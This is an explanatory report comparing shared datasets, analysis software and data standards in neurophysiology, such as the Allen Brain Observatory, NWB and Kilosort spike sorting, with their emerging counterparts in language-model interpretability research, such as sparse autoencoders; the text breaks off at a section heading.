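# Shared Datasets, Analysis Software and Data Standards in Neuroscience, and Their Counterparts in Interpretability Research

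## What does it take for one laboratory's work to build on another's?

Neurophysiology is the branch of neuroscience that measures the activity of nerve cells, often in living animals. For most of its history, each laboratory kept its own recordings and wrote much of its own software. Over the past two decades, some groups have produced large survey recordings, programs that find individual neurons in raw signals, and agreed file formats for the whole field to use. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside language models, have begun to publish shared resources of their own.

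Teeters and Sommer (2009), in *CRCNS.ORG*, described direct contact with the experimenters as the normal way to obtain neurophysiology data. Such requests often fail. *Neurophysiological recordings from parietal areas of macaque brain* cites earlier surveys in which researchers ignored between 14 and 41% of requests for data and only 27 to 59% succeeded. Sharing takes time even when a laboratory is willing. In an interview with Borthwick, in *Breaking Down the Data Barriers in Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Karel Svoboda said that making a dataset understandable to a single collaborator takes a full week or more. As he spoke, he was looking at a stack of notebooks with some 300 Post-it notes, which a departing postdoc had left behind along with the hard drives.

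### How researchers record neurons

Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Neuroscientists mostly use one of two methods to follow many neurons at once.

One way to record neural activity is to put electrodes in the brain. The Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon shank, 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section, with 960 recording sites along it. The experimenter chooses 384 sites to record at a time, and the probe samples each one 30,000 times a second (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018, *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*). This produces more than 11 million voltage measurements a second, or about a gigabyte of data a minute. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a newer version for monkeys, which has 4,416 sites on a 45-millimetre shank but also records from 384 at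 a time.

These measurements don't identify the neurons they come from. A site picks up voltage from whatever cells are active nearby, and one neuron's spikes often appear on more than a dozen sites. Before researchers can study what a neuron responds to, a program has to work out which spikes came from the same cell. This step is called spike sorting, and its output is a list of units, each a set of spikes that the program assigns to one neuron. A sorter may merge two neurons into one unit or miss some of a neuron's spikes, and its error rate may change as the brain moves against the probe. In 2018, Steinmetz and colleagues still considered careful manual checking essential.

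The other method is two-photon calcium imaging. Researchers use a microscope to film neurons containing a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does during a spike. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, explain that imaging can target a genetically defined type of cell and record the same cells over many days, which is hard to do with a probe. They add that most studies film at only 1 to 30 frames a second, typically in a single plane less than a millimetre deep, and that the glow measures spikes only indirectly.

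Calcium imaging measures a neuron's spikes indirectly, through fluorescence, and can miss many of them. Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, filmed neurons in anaesthetised mice while an electrode attached to the same cell recorded its spikes. They analysed 48 neurons and degraded the films to resemble those of an ordinary experiment with hundreds of cells in view. At a false-alarm probability of 1%, standard software often detected fewer than 10% of isolated single spikes, roughly 20 to 30% of pairs and around 80% of bursts of five. A stretch of calcium film with no detected spikes is therefore weak evidence that the neuron was silent.

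The films need processing as well. For *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells*, the researchers used a shared program, Suite2p, to correct for movement, find the cells, extract a brightness trace for each and estimate the underlying activity. They also subtracted the glow of the surrounding tissue:

F = F_raw − 0.7 × F_neu

Here F_raw is the brightness measured over the cell and F_neu is the brightness of the tissue around it. The 0.7 is a choice, and Huang and colleagues, who could check against real spikes, found that the best value differed between neurons and averaged 0.82 in the 20 cells that carried the faster of their two indicators. They judged the effect on detection to be modest. Still, anyone who receives only the finished trace has to accept the 0.7 and every other decision that went into producing it.

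The choice of instrument matters more. Siegle and colleagues compared probes and imaging in the same areas of mouse visual cortex, showing the mice the same images. A larger share of neurons responded in the probe recordings, while the responding neurons looked more selective in the imaging data. A second laboratory that used either dataset without knowing which method produced it could easily mistake a property of the instrument for a property of the brain.

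### What interpretability researchers look at

A language model takes in text as a series of word fragments and predicts the next one. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each fragment, and the next layer works from these lists, which are called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what information activations carry (for example, that the text is in French or that a quotation is still open) and which parts of that information the model uses to produce its output.

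Interpretability researchers can measure a model more completely than neuroscientists can measure a brain. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run, a researcher can read every activation in full, run the same text again, and change an activation to see what happens to the output. None of this requires surgery or a probe that can drift out of place. But the numbers are still hard to interpret, because a single number in an activation tends to rise for many unrelated kinds of text, and a property that a person would recognise tends to be spread across many numbers.

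A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active features in a large learned set, called its dictionary. They use it to replace an unreadable list of numbers with a short list of features that a person can try to describe in words.

A sparse autoencoder thus has roughly the same role as a spike sorter in neuroscience, standing between the raw signal and the things people want to study. But neurons exist whether or not a sorter finds them, and with enough effort an experimenter can check the sorter's output by attaching an electrode to one. Nobody has a comparable independent way to establish which features a language model contains.

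### A file, a way to read it, and the facts about the experiment

Suppose a student wants to reanalyse the recordings behind *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, a study of hearing in birds from Frédéric Theunissen's laboratory. The laboratory put its data on CRCNS, a public repository for neuroscience recordings. The student can download files containing the spike times and the sounds the experimenters used.

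To use the files, the student also needs a way to read them and facts about the experiment. The laboratory provides a notebook for one of its two datasets, with runnable code that plots any unit's responses to any sound. A separate document explains the data format. She must know that one dataset comes from freely behaving birds and the other from anaesthetised birds, which she could not safely infer from the spike times alone. If she wants to redo the spike sorting, she has to get the raw voltages from a shared drive, where they are stored in the recording equipment's native format.

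Teeters, Godfrey and colleagues (2015) point out in *Neurodata Without Borders* that neural signals are often impossible to interpret without facts such as the properties of the stimulus, the hardware set-up and what the animal was doing. The numbers are comparatively easy to store, but these facts are hard to describe because experiments differ so much and keep changing.

The student's needs correspond loosely to three kinds of shared resource. A dataset is the recording, and a large example is the Allen Brain Observatory, a survey of the mouse visual system. A program turns the recording into something a person can analyse, as Suite2p does for films and Kilosort for the voltages from probes. A data standard is an agreement about how to name, structure and store data and the facts about them. Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) is one for recordings of neural activity. Vu (2014), in *A Standard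 for Neuroscience Data*, likened the idea to JPEG, the image format that lets people open one another's photographs without special software. The comparison is a little generous, because understanding a neural recording usually requires knowing how it was made, while a photograph makes sense to a viewer who knows nothing about the camera.

CRCNS does not enforce a format, so when the student moves on to a second laboratory's recording, her notebook for the bird data will probably fail on the new files, and she will have to write new code to read them. If both laboratories used a common format, one program could read both recordings.

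Each kind of resource is of limited use without the others. De Vries, Siegle and Koch observe in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* that a download link does little for a user who doesn't understand the file's contents or lacks the software to open it. Sharing only raw data would exclude most users, because few have the means or inclination to build their own processing pipelines. But if the data were reduced to a table of results for each cell, users could only study the questions its makers had thought of.

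Interpretability researchers share dictionaries of features, benchmarks, and software libraries that read and change activations while a model runs. These do not correspond exactly to datasets, analysis software and data standards. For instance, a released dictionary is part of a trained program, but people also browse its features much as they would browse a dataset.

A single laboratory launched CRCNS in 2008. The NWB pilot project began in July 2014 with a one-year deadline, and its team released a first version of the format in July 2015. On July 13, 2016, the Allen Institute released its first survey data, from more than 18,000 neurons in four areas of the mouse visual cortex, in NWB format (Allen Institute, *Allen Brain Observatory Launched*, 2016). Neuropixels recordings followed in October 2019. In 2020 INCF, an international body for neuroscience data standards, endorsed NWB (INCF,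 *New paper about the Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) standards effort*, 2022). The first large open dictionaries for language models date from 2024, sixteen years after CRCNS and eight after the first Observatory release.

### Accumulation and its four signs

From here on, "accumulation" means that later work uses an earlier group's product as its input instead of making it again. Making a file public allows accumulation but does not guarantee it. Running a new analysis on the bird study's spike times counts as accumulation, while only citing the study's conclusions does not.

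Four things that an outsider can observe would count as signs of accumulation:

- outsiders reuse a product;
- researchers score rival methods on the same material;
- a correction reaches results already published;
- developers can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

These four working criteria are this report's own. They cover only how work passes from one group to another, so a field could meet all four and still be building on a mistake.

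Reuse means a new analysis by people who did not produce the data or tool. It is hard to count because authors often cite the original paper, or only the repository, or nothing. De Vries and colleagues give the example of a calibration dataset from Svoboda's laboratory, which pairs calcium imaging with known spikes. Google Scholar tracked five citations of the dataset itself, but after a closer look at the literature, they estimated that probably more than 100 papers had used it. A low citation count is therefore poor evidence that nobody has built on a dataset.

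When laboratories test rival methods on the same data, a difference in scores can't be explained by one laboratory having better animals or a better microscope. Huang and colleagues compared three programs that estimate spikes from fluorescence, running all of them on the same neurons, whose true spikes were known independently (the "ground truth"). The three programs performed about equally well on average, and all of them fell far short of what was possible when the researchers tuned detection to each neuron's known spikes. If three laboratories had each tested one program on their own recordings, nobody could have told whether the programs or the recordings caused the shortfall.

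A correction can reach published results only if someone can recompute them. If researchers settled on a better value than the 0.7 in the formula above, they could recompute an old trace only if the cell's original brightness and that of the surrounding tissue had been kept. The Allen Brain Observatory's imaging files include the tissue traces and other intermediate steps, and the institute has also put the raw films online, so its traces can be recomputed. Correcting published results also requires a paper that identifies the data and program version behind each result, and a person willing to do the work. Such correction is therefore the most demanding of the four signs, and probably the most important when a widely used tool turns out to have a fault.

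The early history of NWB shows how parts of a standard can be made replaceable. In the March 2015 prototype, any change to the format required changing the code that read and wrote the files, which would have become unmanageable once several laboratories began to add extensions. Teeters and colleagues moved the definition of the format into a separate specification file, so that developers could extend the format by editing only that file. Rübel, Tritt and colleagues (2022), in *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science*, carried the separation further. INCF mentions a prototype that stores NWB data in Zarr, a format that suits cloud storage, instead of the original HDF5. The separation does not always hold in practice, however. When the Allen Institute updated its Neuropixels files to the latest version of NWB, older versions of its own reading software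 could no longer open them.

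## What did the Allen Brain Observatory share, and what did others do with it?

The Allen Brain Observatory is a set of standard instruments and procedures that staff at the Allen Institute in Seattle use to record from neurons in awake mice. They used it to survey the mouse visual system twice, first with two-photon calcium imaging and then with Neuropixels probes, and released both surveys under the name Visual Coding.

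In much of the earlier work on vision, experimenters studied one brain area at a time and adjusted the stimulus by hand to suit each neuron. The Allen staff instead showed their mice a fixed programme of images and recorded the neurons' activity. They wanted the recordings to serve many studies, so they did not set out to test a single hypothesis. De Vries and colleagues explain that the staff took the idea from astronomy, where large surveys of the sky are common. Lewis, in *Allen Institute Launches Brain Observatory*, quoted a description of the project as an "industrial approach to surveying the active brain".

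The programme included striped patterns called gratings, which test whether a neuron responds best to a particular orientation or speed. Researchers used small patches and spots to locate each neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual scene to which it responds. The mice also saw photographs, film clips (including one from Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*) and a plain grey screen. Each mouse stood on a disk with its head fixed in place and could run freely, but had no task. The surveys are therefore of little use for studying decisions, and the institute later made separate surveys of mice performing a visual task.

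In the imaging survey, the staff recorded more than 63,000 neurons in six areas and four layers of the cortex. They used 14 transgenic lines, strains of mice in which only certain kinds of neuron make the fluorescent protein. The Neuropixels survey covers the same six areas and several deeper structures, more than 14 brain regions in all. It contains over 40,000 units that passed the institute's quality checks, but for most of them users cannot tell what type of cell produced the spikes.

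The Neuropixels units come from 58 mice with one session each, according to *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, a study that reuses them. The institute had expected a larger dataset. In its grant abstract for a later project, reproduced in NIH RePORTER's *OpenScope*, it promised recordings from about 100,000 cells in 100 mice, though the cell count may include units that would have failed the quality checks.

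### One session, from the rig to a download

For a Neuropixels session, the staff first find the six visual areas by mapping which part of the visual scene each patch of cortex responds to, then aim one probe at each area. The mouse watches a screen 15 centimetres from its right eye while cameras film its body and eye 30 times a second. A light sensor lets the staff line up the videos and the images on the screen with the neural recording.

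The staff then run the spike-sorting program Kilosort2 on the voltages. They package the spike times in one NWB file with each unit's position in the brain, the stimuli, the running speed and the eye tracking. De Vries and colleagues describe each file as a complete record of one session in one animal. The institute puts copies in Amazon's public data registry, the neurophysiology archive DANDI, and its own data warehouse.

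Most users start with the AllenSDK, a Python package. They can use it to find all sessions that meet some condition, such as a particular mouse line, download the files, and extract the spike times or traces. The institute also built a website with summary plots for every cell in the imaging survey. It did not build one for later data because the site was expensive to develop and most users preferred to work with the data in their own software.

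The raw voltages are far larger than the processed results. If the recording software stores each sample in two bytes, six probes with 384 active sites each, sampled 30,000 times a second, produce

6 × 384 × 30,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 138 megabytes per second.

According to *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, the system also saves a separate low-frequency signal at 2,500 samples a second per site. This adds about 12 megabytes a second, for a total of 150 megabytes a second, or 540 gigabytes an hour. De Vries and colleagues report about 1.2 terabytes of raw data per session, which at this rate is about two and a quarter hours of recording. That length is plausible because in one of the survey's two stimulus schedules, the film clips and half an hour of blank screen alone took more than an hour, and the gratings took additional time.

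The raw data for all 58 sessions total about 70 terabytes, and downloading one session at 100 megabits a second would take more than a day. The spike times for an average session would fill only about 0.2 gigabytes, assuming that each of its roughly 700 units fired five times a second and each spike time took eight bytes.

The institute released more than the small files. It shared processed data for people who wanted to study the brain and raw data for people who wanted to improve the processing. It did so because neurophysiologists have no agreed way to summarize an experiment. They disagree about how to sort spikes, how to outline cells in a film and what to measure afterwards. In fields such as gene expression, by contrast, researchers can often reduce an experiment to a table of cells and genes that suits most purposes. De Vries and colleagues later called it "fortuitous" that they had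 provided both kinds of data, because people used both.

### What outsiders did with the surveys

By the end of 2022, de Vries and colleagues had counted 104 papers and preprints with a new analysis of the two surveys. The first authors came from 50 institutions. Nobody appears to have published a later count, but researchers still use the recordings. *Relative timing and coupling of neural population bursts in large-scale recordings*, which appeared in February 2026, uses the responses of 30 mice to moving gratings.

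In the total of 104, a paper built entirely on the surveys counts the same as one that used them for a single check. The total also doesn't show why people chose the surveys. Markus Meister, who reviewed the paper by de Vries and colleagues, pointed out that data from the CRCNS repository had led to a similar number of publications, over a longer period, without any common format. The Observatory's size and documentation may have mattered as much as its use of NWB.

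Some researchers found things in the surveys that the Allen staff had not been looking for. Fritsche and colleagues (2022) studied adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to respond less to a stimulus that was shown recently. They analysed 2,365 neurons from the Neuropixels survey and found that a single grating weakened the response to another of the same orientation up to eight trials, or 22 seconds, later, despite the other gratings shown in between. This lasting effect appeared in all six cortical areas, but in the visual parts of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, responses recovered after one or two trials. The survey suited this question because it contained a long series of gratings in many orientations and recordings from both cortex and thalamus.

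Sweeney and Clopath (2020), in *Population coupling predicts the plasticity of stimulus responses in cortical circuits*, measured how far each neuron's preferred orientation shifted within an imaging session. They could do this because, in some sessions, the mice saw ten minutes of moving gratings at the start and another ten at the end, with 42 minutes of mixed stimuli in between. In their computer model of a neural circuit, neurons with more changeable connections had less stable preferences and also tended to be active when the neurons around them were. Likewise, in the mice, a neuron's preference shifted more if its activity followed that of the surrounding population more closely.

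Other groups used the surveys to test methods. The imaging survey helped developers of programs that find cells in films, because its mouse lines differ in how many neurons glow, from a dozen in some films to around 400 in others. Developers can therefore check whether a program that works on sparse films also works on crowded ones. Buccino and colleagues (2020) ran six spike sorters on the raw voltages to see how far the sorters agreed.

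Montijn and colleagues (2021) used the Neuropixels survey to demonstrate ZETA, a statistical test of whether a neuron responds to an event. Unlike many such tests, ZETA doesn't require the analyst to divide time into bins, whose width can affect the result. They applied it to a part of the session that the Allen staff had included to identify cell types. In some mice, one class of inhibitory neuron carries a light-sensitive protein, so a flash of blue light makes those neurons fire. ZETA detected these neurons, as well as nearby ones that went quiet just after the flash and recovered later, so recordings meant for identifying cells also showed how the circuit reacts when one class of neuron fires.

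Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021) used the imaging survey to test artificial neural networks as models of the mouse visual system. Neuroscientists often divide the visual system into a ventral pathway, associated with recognising objects, and a dorsal pathway, associated with motion and position. Bakhtiari and colleagues trained two networks on the same objective, one with a single pathway and one with two parallel pathways. The single-pathway network resembled only the ventral areas of the mouse brain, while the two-pathway network resembled both ventral and dorsal areas.

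Laboratories with their own recordings used the surveys for comparison. Stringer and colleagues (2021) imaged up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice viewing gratings. They could use the neurons' activity to distinguish orientations that differed by less than 0.4 degrees, about a hundred times finer than mice can manage in behavioural tests. Because the imaging method might have produced this result, they compared their neurons' trial-to-trial variability with that in the Neuropixels survey and found the two nearly identical. They posted the comparison less than a month after the survey's release, which would hardly have been possible if they had needed to set up their own probe recordings.

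Schneider and colleagues (2021) used the survey data to study why fast rhythms in the visual thalamus and the primary visual cortex tend to rise and fall together. They thought that this synchrony was a consequence of the signals that the thalamus sends to the cortex. On another theory, areas must synchronise before they can pass information to each other. The survey data supported Schneider and colleagues' explanation but could not establish cause, because nobody had interfered with the cortex. They therefore made new recordings in which they silenced the cortex, and the synchrony between the two areas did not change.

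### The hippocampus

At least three studies used the Neuropixels survey to examine the hippocampus, which the Allen staff had not set out to study. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation, and in mice it lies beneath the visual cortex. The cortex is about a millimetre thick, but a probe's active sites span 3.84 millimetres, as *Associations between in vitro, in vivo and in silico cell classes* notes. The staff pushed the probes 2 to 3.5 millimetres into the brain to reach the visual thalamus as well as the cortex. The probes passed through the hippocampus on the way, and the staff kept the recordings from there too.

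Nitzan and colleagues (2022) used the low-frequency signal to find sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity in the hippocampus. Many neuroscientists think ripples help transfer information to the rest of the brain. Nitzan and colleagues found that activity across the visual cortex became more closely linked to hippocampal activity during a ripple. Nitzan told de Vries and colleagues that he had first asked only how the different areas responded to ripples. Because the probes crossed the hippocampus at several points along its length, he could then ask whether ripples from different places had different effects.

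Jeong and colleagues (2023) examined the same question in more detail and found that some neurons in the visual cortex responded mainly to ripples from the dorsal hippocampus, and others to ripples from its intermediate part. The two groups were mixed within the cortex rather than in separate patches.

Purandare and Mehta (2023), in *Mega-scale movie-fields in the mouse visuo-hippocampal network*, asked whether neurons in the hippocampus respond to a film. They used recordings from 24 mice that had watched a clip 30 times in its normal order and then 10 times with the frames scrambled. The mice watched both versions again after half an hour of blank screen. Many hippocampal neurons fired at particular moments in the film, often as reliably as neurons in the visual cortex. When the frames were out of order, these responses disappeared from the hippocampus but not from the visual cortex. The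 mice had seen the clip before the recording, so its order was familiar. The result suggests that the hippocampal neurons depended on that order more than on any single image.

The Allen staff had included the scrambled film in a survey of vision, but it was also the control that Purandare and Mehta needed. Purandare and Mehta could not change the film or add a condition. All three studies rely on the same set of recordings, so an undetected fault in those recordings could affect them all. The institute's partners now treat the hippocampus as part of what the surveys offer. *Allen Brain Observatory*, the data's entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, lists it alongside the visual cortex and thalamus.

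### What users found difficult

De Vries and colleagues interviewed eight scientists who had published papers using the surveys. Several complained of slow downloads and of trouble understanding how the institute had processed the data. Others ran into the format update that stopped older versions of the AllenSDK from opening the Neuropixels files. Some, especially those who worked in the rival programming environment Matlab, avoided the AllenSDK and downloaded the NWB files from a list of web addresses. Some had to learn to use their university's computing cluster because the dataset was so large. One user reported that a journal reviewer had doubted whether people could properly check data they had not collected themselves.

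In most cases the users solved their problems by writing to scientists at the Allen Institute. That help does not appear in any download count, and a small laboratory might struggle to provide it for years after a release. The interviews probably understate the difficulties, because all eight people had published and the sample did not include anyone who gave up on the data.

The institute now has more teaching material for newcomers. In *OpenScope databook & Visual Coding dataset*, Maura presents a public collection of notebooks that show how to open NWB files, plot receptive fields and run more advanced analyses. Summer schools also give students the surveys to use in projects, some of which have become papers.

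The one regret De Vries and colleagues have about the release itself is that they did not make digital object identifiers (DOIs), permanent codes that a paper can cite, an integral part of it. Without them, the institute had to search the literature for cases of reuse, and its count of 104 may well be too low. DOIs would have helped but not solved the problem, because authors often leave them out.

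### Why the two surveys disagree

The two surveys cover the same six areas of cortex, and the staff used similar stimuli and procedures for both, but the recorded responses differ. Siegle and colleagues found more responsive neurons in the probe data and more selective ones in the imaging data for every type of stimulus they compared.

Part of the explanation is that calcium imaging misses isolated spikes. Suppose a neuron fires five spikes whenever the mouse sees a vertical grating and one spike for any other orientation. At the detection rates that Huang and colleagues measured, imaging would register a response to about eight in ten vertical gratings and to fewer than one in ten of the others. The neuron would seem at least eight times as responsive to vertical gratings, when it is actually five times as responsive, so imaging would overstate its selectivity. A neuron that fired only single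 spikes might not seem to respond at all.

Probe recordings also have biases. A spike sorter identifies a neuron by its repeated spikes, so it is likely to miss neurons that rarely fire. It may also add a neighbouring neuron's spikes to a unit, which will then appear to respond to anything that excites either neuron. Both errors tend to raise the share of units that count as responsive.

To test how much the imaging method contributed, Siegle and colleagues calculated the fluorescence that the spikes from the probe recordings would have produced, then analysed these simulated traces in the same way as real ones. This closed part of the gap, but the shares of responsive neurons matched only when the researchers also excluded units that were likely to contain other neurons' spikes and units with very few detected events. The agreement therefore depends partly on where an analyst sets those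 limits. The two sets of recordings also came from different mice, as the editors noted when they accepted the paper, so nobody could compare the measurements neuron by neuron.

How much this matters depends on the question. Stringer and colleagues found that responses varied from trial to trial by almost the same amount in their imaging as in the Allen probe recordings. But the fraction of neurons in an area that respond to gratings differs between the two surveys. It would be a mistake to combine the surveys, or to compare one's own imaging with the Allen probe data, without correcting for the instrument. Meister asked whether any of the published papers had misused the surveys, and de Vries and colleagues replied that they had not yet found any that did. They added that fear of such misuse was a major reason some of their colleagues hesitated to share data.

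### OpenScope

Several of the users whom de Vries and colleagues interviewed wanted recordings with different stimuli, ideally chosen together with the wider community. The institute already had a program of this kind, OpenScope, through which outside scientists can propose experiments that Allen staff carry out on the Observatory's rigs free of charge. According to the Allen Institute's *OpenScope 2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024), outside experts review the proposals once a year for scientific merit and feasibility, and the review is double-blind.

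The institute released the survey data before publishing its own analyses. By contrast, an OpenScope team has the data to itself for at least a year after the recordings end and supplies the first and last authors of the main paper, according to the Allen Institute's *OpenScope*. The institute then publishes the data on DANDI in NWB format. This period of exclusive access gives outsiders a reason to bring their best ideas to a shared facility, but it also postpones reuse. The US National Institutes of Health fund the experiments, with a grant of $1,501,246 in fiscal 2021.

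The projects vary widely. Neuroscience News' *OpenScope Project Unveils Brain's Secrets* describes a group of four that includes studies of texture, motion and the effects of psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. Mehta, whose work on films and the hippocampus had relied on the survey, is the contact for Vision2Hippocampus, which studies how the brain gets from visual signals to the more abstract activity of the hippocampus. The version of its data that the Allen Institute (2026) published on DANDI in March 2026 has a DOI and contains 156 files totaling 559 gibibytes.

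Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, used OpenScope to study illusory contours, the edges that people see where a picture only suggests them. Their images contained four segments that together suggested a bar across an empty gap. They also cut two such images in half and recombined the halves into new images that had the same segments but no longer suggested a bar. A neuron that responded to one of the original images but to neither of the recombined ones could not have been responding to a single segment. About 4.3% of the neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex responded this way.

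Shin and colleagues found a clue to where the signal came from in six-probe recordings from 12 mice. If one neuron's spikes regularly follow another's after a very short delay, the first may be receiving input from the second, though this timing is only indirect evidence of a connection. The neurons that responded to the illusory bar had more of these apparent inputs from higher visual areas than the neurons that responded to single segments. In separate experiments, Shin and colleagues used light to activate the illusory-bar neurons while the mouse saw no image, and this recreated the cortex's usual pattern of activity for the illusion. These experiments went beyond the recordings that OpenScope offers, much as Schneider and colleagues had needed their own experiment to follow up what they saw in the survey.

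OpenScope has since changed how it chooses experiments. After several rounds, its organisers noticed that many proposals concerned predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next. They decided to design one experiment with the whole community instead of running separate ones. The Transmitter's *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing*, written by one of OpenScope's founders, describes how more than 50 scientists spent a year reviewing the evidence in a shared online document. They left over 1,900 comments, and when they were unsure about a paper, they sometimes asked its authors to join the discussion.

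The review led the group to suspect that the brain uses several mechanisms of prediction and switches between them according to context, so they designed the experiment to vary the context. Allen staff began recording in April 2025, and the group used the pilot data to revise the design. They posted some of the recordings on DANDI within weeks of collecting them, rather than after the usual year.

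## How does Kilosort find individual neurons in a recording?

The Allen staff sorted their Neuropixels recordings with Kilosort2, a version of the free spike-sorting program Kilosort. Marius Pachitariu wrote the first version at University College London and now develops the program at Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes Kilosort as the most widely used sorter for Neuropixels probes.

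### Why the signals are hard to separate

*Fast and accurate spike sorting of high-channel count probes with KiloSort* (Pachitariu, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the program, reports that most neurons' spikes reach 5 to 50 sites on a dense probe, so neighbouring neurons share sites. A sorter can still tell the neurons apart because each neuron's spikes tend to repeat the same pattern. The spikes are largest on the sites nearest the cell, and the voltage on each site rises and falls in a characteristic way over about two milliseconds.

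Activity from other neurons obscures these patterns. Neurons too far from the probe to sort individually produce a continuous background signal, and when two nearby neurons fire at almost the same moment, the probe records the sum of their spikes.

The brain also floats inside the skull, so it shifts against the probe when the animal moves. According to Kilosort's documentation page *Drift correction*, this drift is typically 5 to 20 micrometres or more in a recording of one to two hours. The rows of sites on a Neuropixels 1.0 probe are 20 micrometres apart, so a neuron's largest spikes may move from one row to the next.

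Drift can also create false results. If the probe shifts slightly whenever a mouse starts to run, a neuron with small spikes can move out of range and seem to fall silent during running. Researchers could easily mistake this for a real effect, because most neurons do change their activity when an animal moves.

### Cleaning the voltages

*Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version step by step. Kilosort4 processes a recording in batches of 60,000 samples, or two seconds. It subtracts each site's average from that site's signal, then subtracts the median across all sites at each moment to remove electrical noise that reaches the whole probe. A filter removes frequencies below 300 hertz and leaves the fast voltage changes that spikes produce.

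The next step is whitening. A distant neuron's spike spreads over many sites, so the background noise on neighbouring sites rises and falls together. Kilosort removes this shared noise by replacing each site's voltage with a weighted mixture of that voltage and its neighbours'. If C is the table of covariances between sites, the weights are approximately

W = C^(−1/2).

Many sets of weights would remove the correlations. Kilosort uses the set that changes the data least, which keeps each spike close to its original position. It calculates a site's weights from the nearest 32 sites, because weights calculated from all 384 would partly fit chance patterns in the noise.

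To correct for drift, the program counts the spikes in each batch by size and depth along the probe. When the brain moves, the pattern of counts shifts up or down. The program works out how far the pattern has shifted in each batch and moves the voltages back by the same distance, interpolating between sites. It estimates the movement separately at several depths, since tissue can move more in one place than in another.

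Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues (2021), in *Neuropixels 2.0*, tested the method by using a motor to move the probe up and down in the brains of awake mice, in a 50-micrometre zigzag that repeated every 100 seconds. Before correction, neurons' apparent firing rates varied with the probe's position, with an average absolute correlation of 0.224. Correction reduced this to 0.067, compared with about 0.042 expected by chance. The method cannot follow movements much faster than its two-second batches, and shorter batches would contain too few spikes to form a usable picture.

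The Neuropixels 2.0 designers arranged the probe's recording sites partly to make drift easier to correct in software. The sites form straight columns with 15 micrometres between rows, whereas the earlier probe had staggered sites and wider gaps.

### The recording as a sum of templates

Kilosort treats the cleaned recording as a sum of spikes. It represents each neuron by a template, the average pattern of its spikes across sites and time. In the 2016 paper, Pachitariu and colleagues wrote the model as

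V(i, t) = Σₖ xₖ K_σ(k)(i, t − sₖ) + noise.

V(i, t) is the voltage on site i at time t. The index k numbers the spikes, sₖ is the time at which spike k begins, and σ(k) is the neuron that fired it. K_σ(k) is that neuron's template, and xₖ scales the template to the size of spike k, since a neuron's spikes vary in size. The Σ adds the contributions of all spikes under way at time t, which is reasonable because voltages from different sources in the brain combine almost linearly. The noise term is random variation that no template accounts for.

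Sorting then means finding the templates, spike times and spike sizes that leave as little of the recording unexplained as possible. Kilosort4 has none of these at the start, so it first uses 46,080 generic templates, one for each combination of 1,536 positions on the probe, six waveform shapes and five spatial sizes. It records a spike wherever one of these templates matches the voltages better than nearby templates do.

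This first pass typically misses about half the spikes because it accepts only one spike in each small region of space and time. This does little harm, since the pass is very unlikely to miss every spike from the same neuron. The program summarises each detected spike in a few numbers per site, groups similar spikes, and averages each group into a learned template.

Kilosort then goes through the recording again with the learned templates. At each step, it finds the template that explains the most voltage, subtracts it, and searches what remains.

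For example, suppose two neurons fire at the same instant near three sites. To keep the arithmetic short, the templates below give only the height of the spike on each site:

- template A is (4, 2, 0);
- template B is (0, 2, 4);
- the recording is 1.1A + B = (4.4, 4.2, 4).

The best size for a template is the one that leaves the smallest sum of squares after subtraction. The program can find it by multiplying the recording and the template site by site, adding the products, and dividing by the template's own sum of squares. For A this gives

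(4.4 × 4 + 4.2 × 2 + 4 × 0) / (4² + 2² + 0²) = 26 / 20 = 1.3.

The same calculation for B gives 1.22, so A explains more of the recording and is subtracted first. Subtracting 1.3A leaves (−0.8, 1.6, 4), and B now fits with a size of 19.2 / 20 = 0.96. After the second subtraction, less than 2% of the recording's original sum of squares remains.

Kilosort has recovered both spikes, but their sizes are slightly wrong because the two templates overlap on the middle site and some of B's voltage was at first assigned to A. A sorter that grouped spikes by shape alone would have done worse, because the recorded spike is almost equally large on all three sites and looks like neither template. If the two neurons often fired together, such a sorter could easily report a third neuron that does not exist.

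Kilosort4 also uses subtraction to get a cleaner version of each spike. It takes what remains after all the subtractions and adds back only that spike's template. For A, this gives (4.4, 2.28, 0.16), very close to the true (4.4, 2.2, 0). For B, it gives (−0.8, 1.6, 4), which is further from the true (0, 2, 4) because the program subtracted too much of A.

Pachitariu and colleagues argued in 2016 that taking the best match first suits spikes, because they are rare and seldom overlap much across a whole probe. In other problems this approach can fail badly, because an early mistake spoils every later step. Pachitariu and colleagues also gave each neuron a typical spike size and penalised departures from it, which would have pulled the 1.3 in the example back towards 1.

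The search would still be slow without two shortcuts. A template for 384 sites and 61 time samples contains over 23,000 numbers, but Pachitariu and colleagues found that three pairs of simpler patterns, each with one pattern across sites and one over time, reproduced it almost exactly. Using these patterns instead of the full template cuts the number of operations in the comparison about 128-fold. Subtracting a spike also changes only nearby voltages, so a graphics card can subtract many well-separated spikes at once. Kilosort4 repeats the search 50 times on each batch, and the later rounds are fast because few spikes remain.

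### From spikes to neurons

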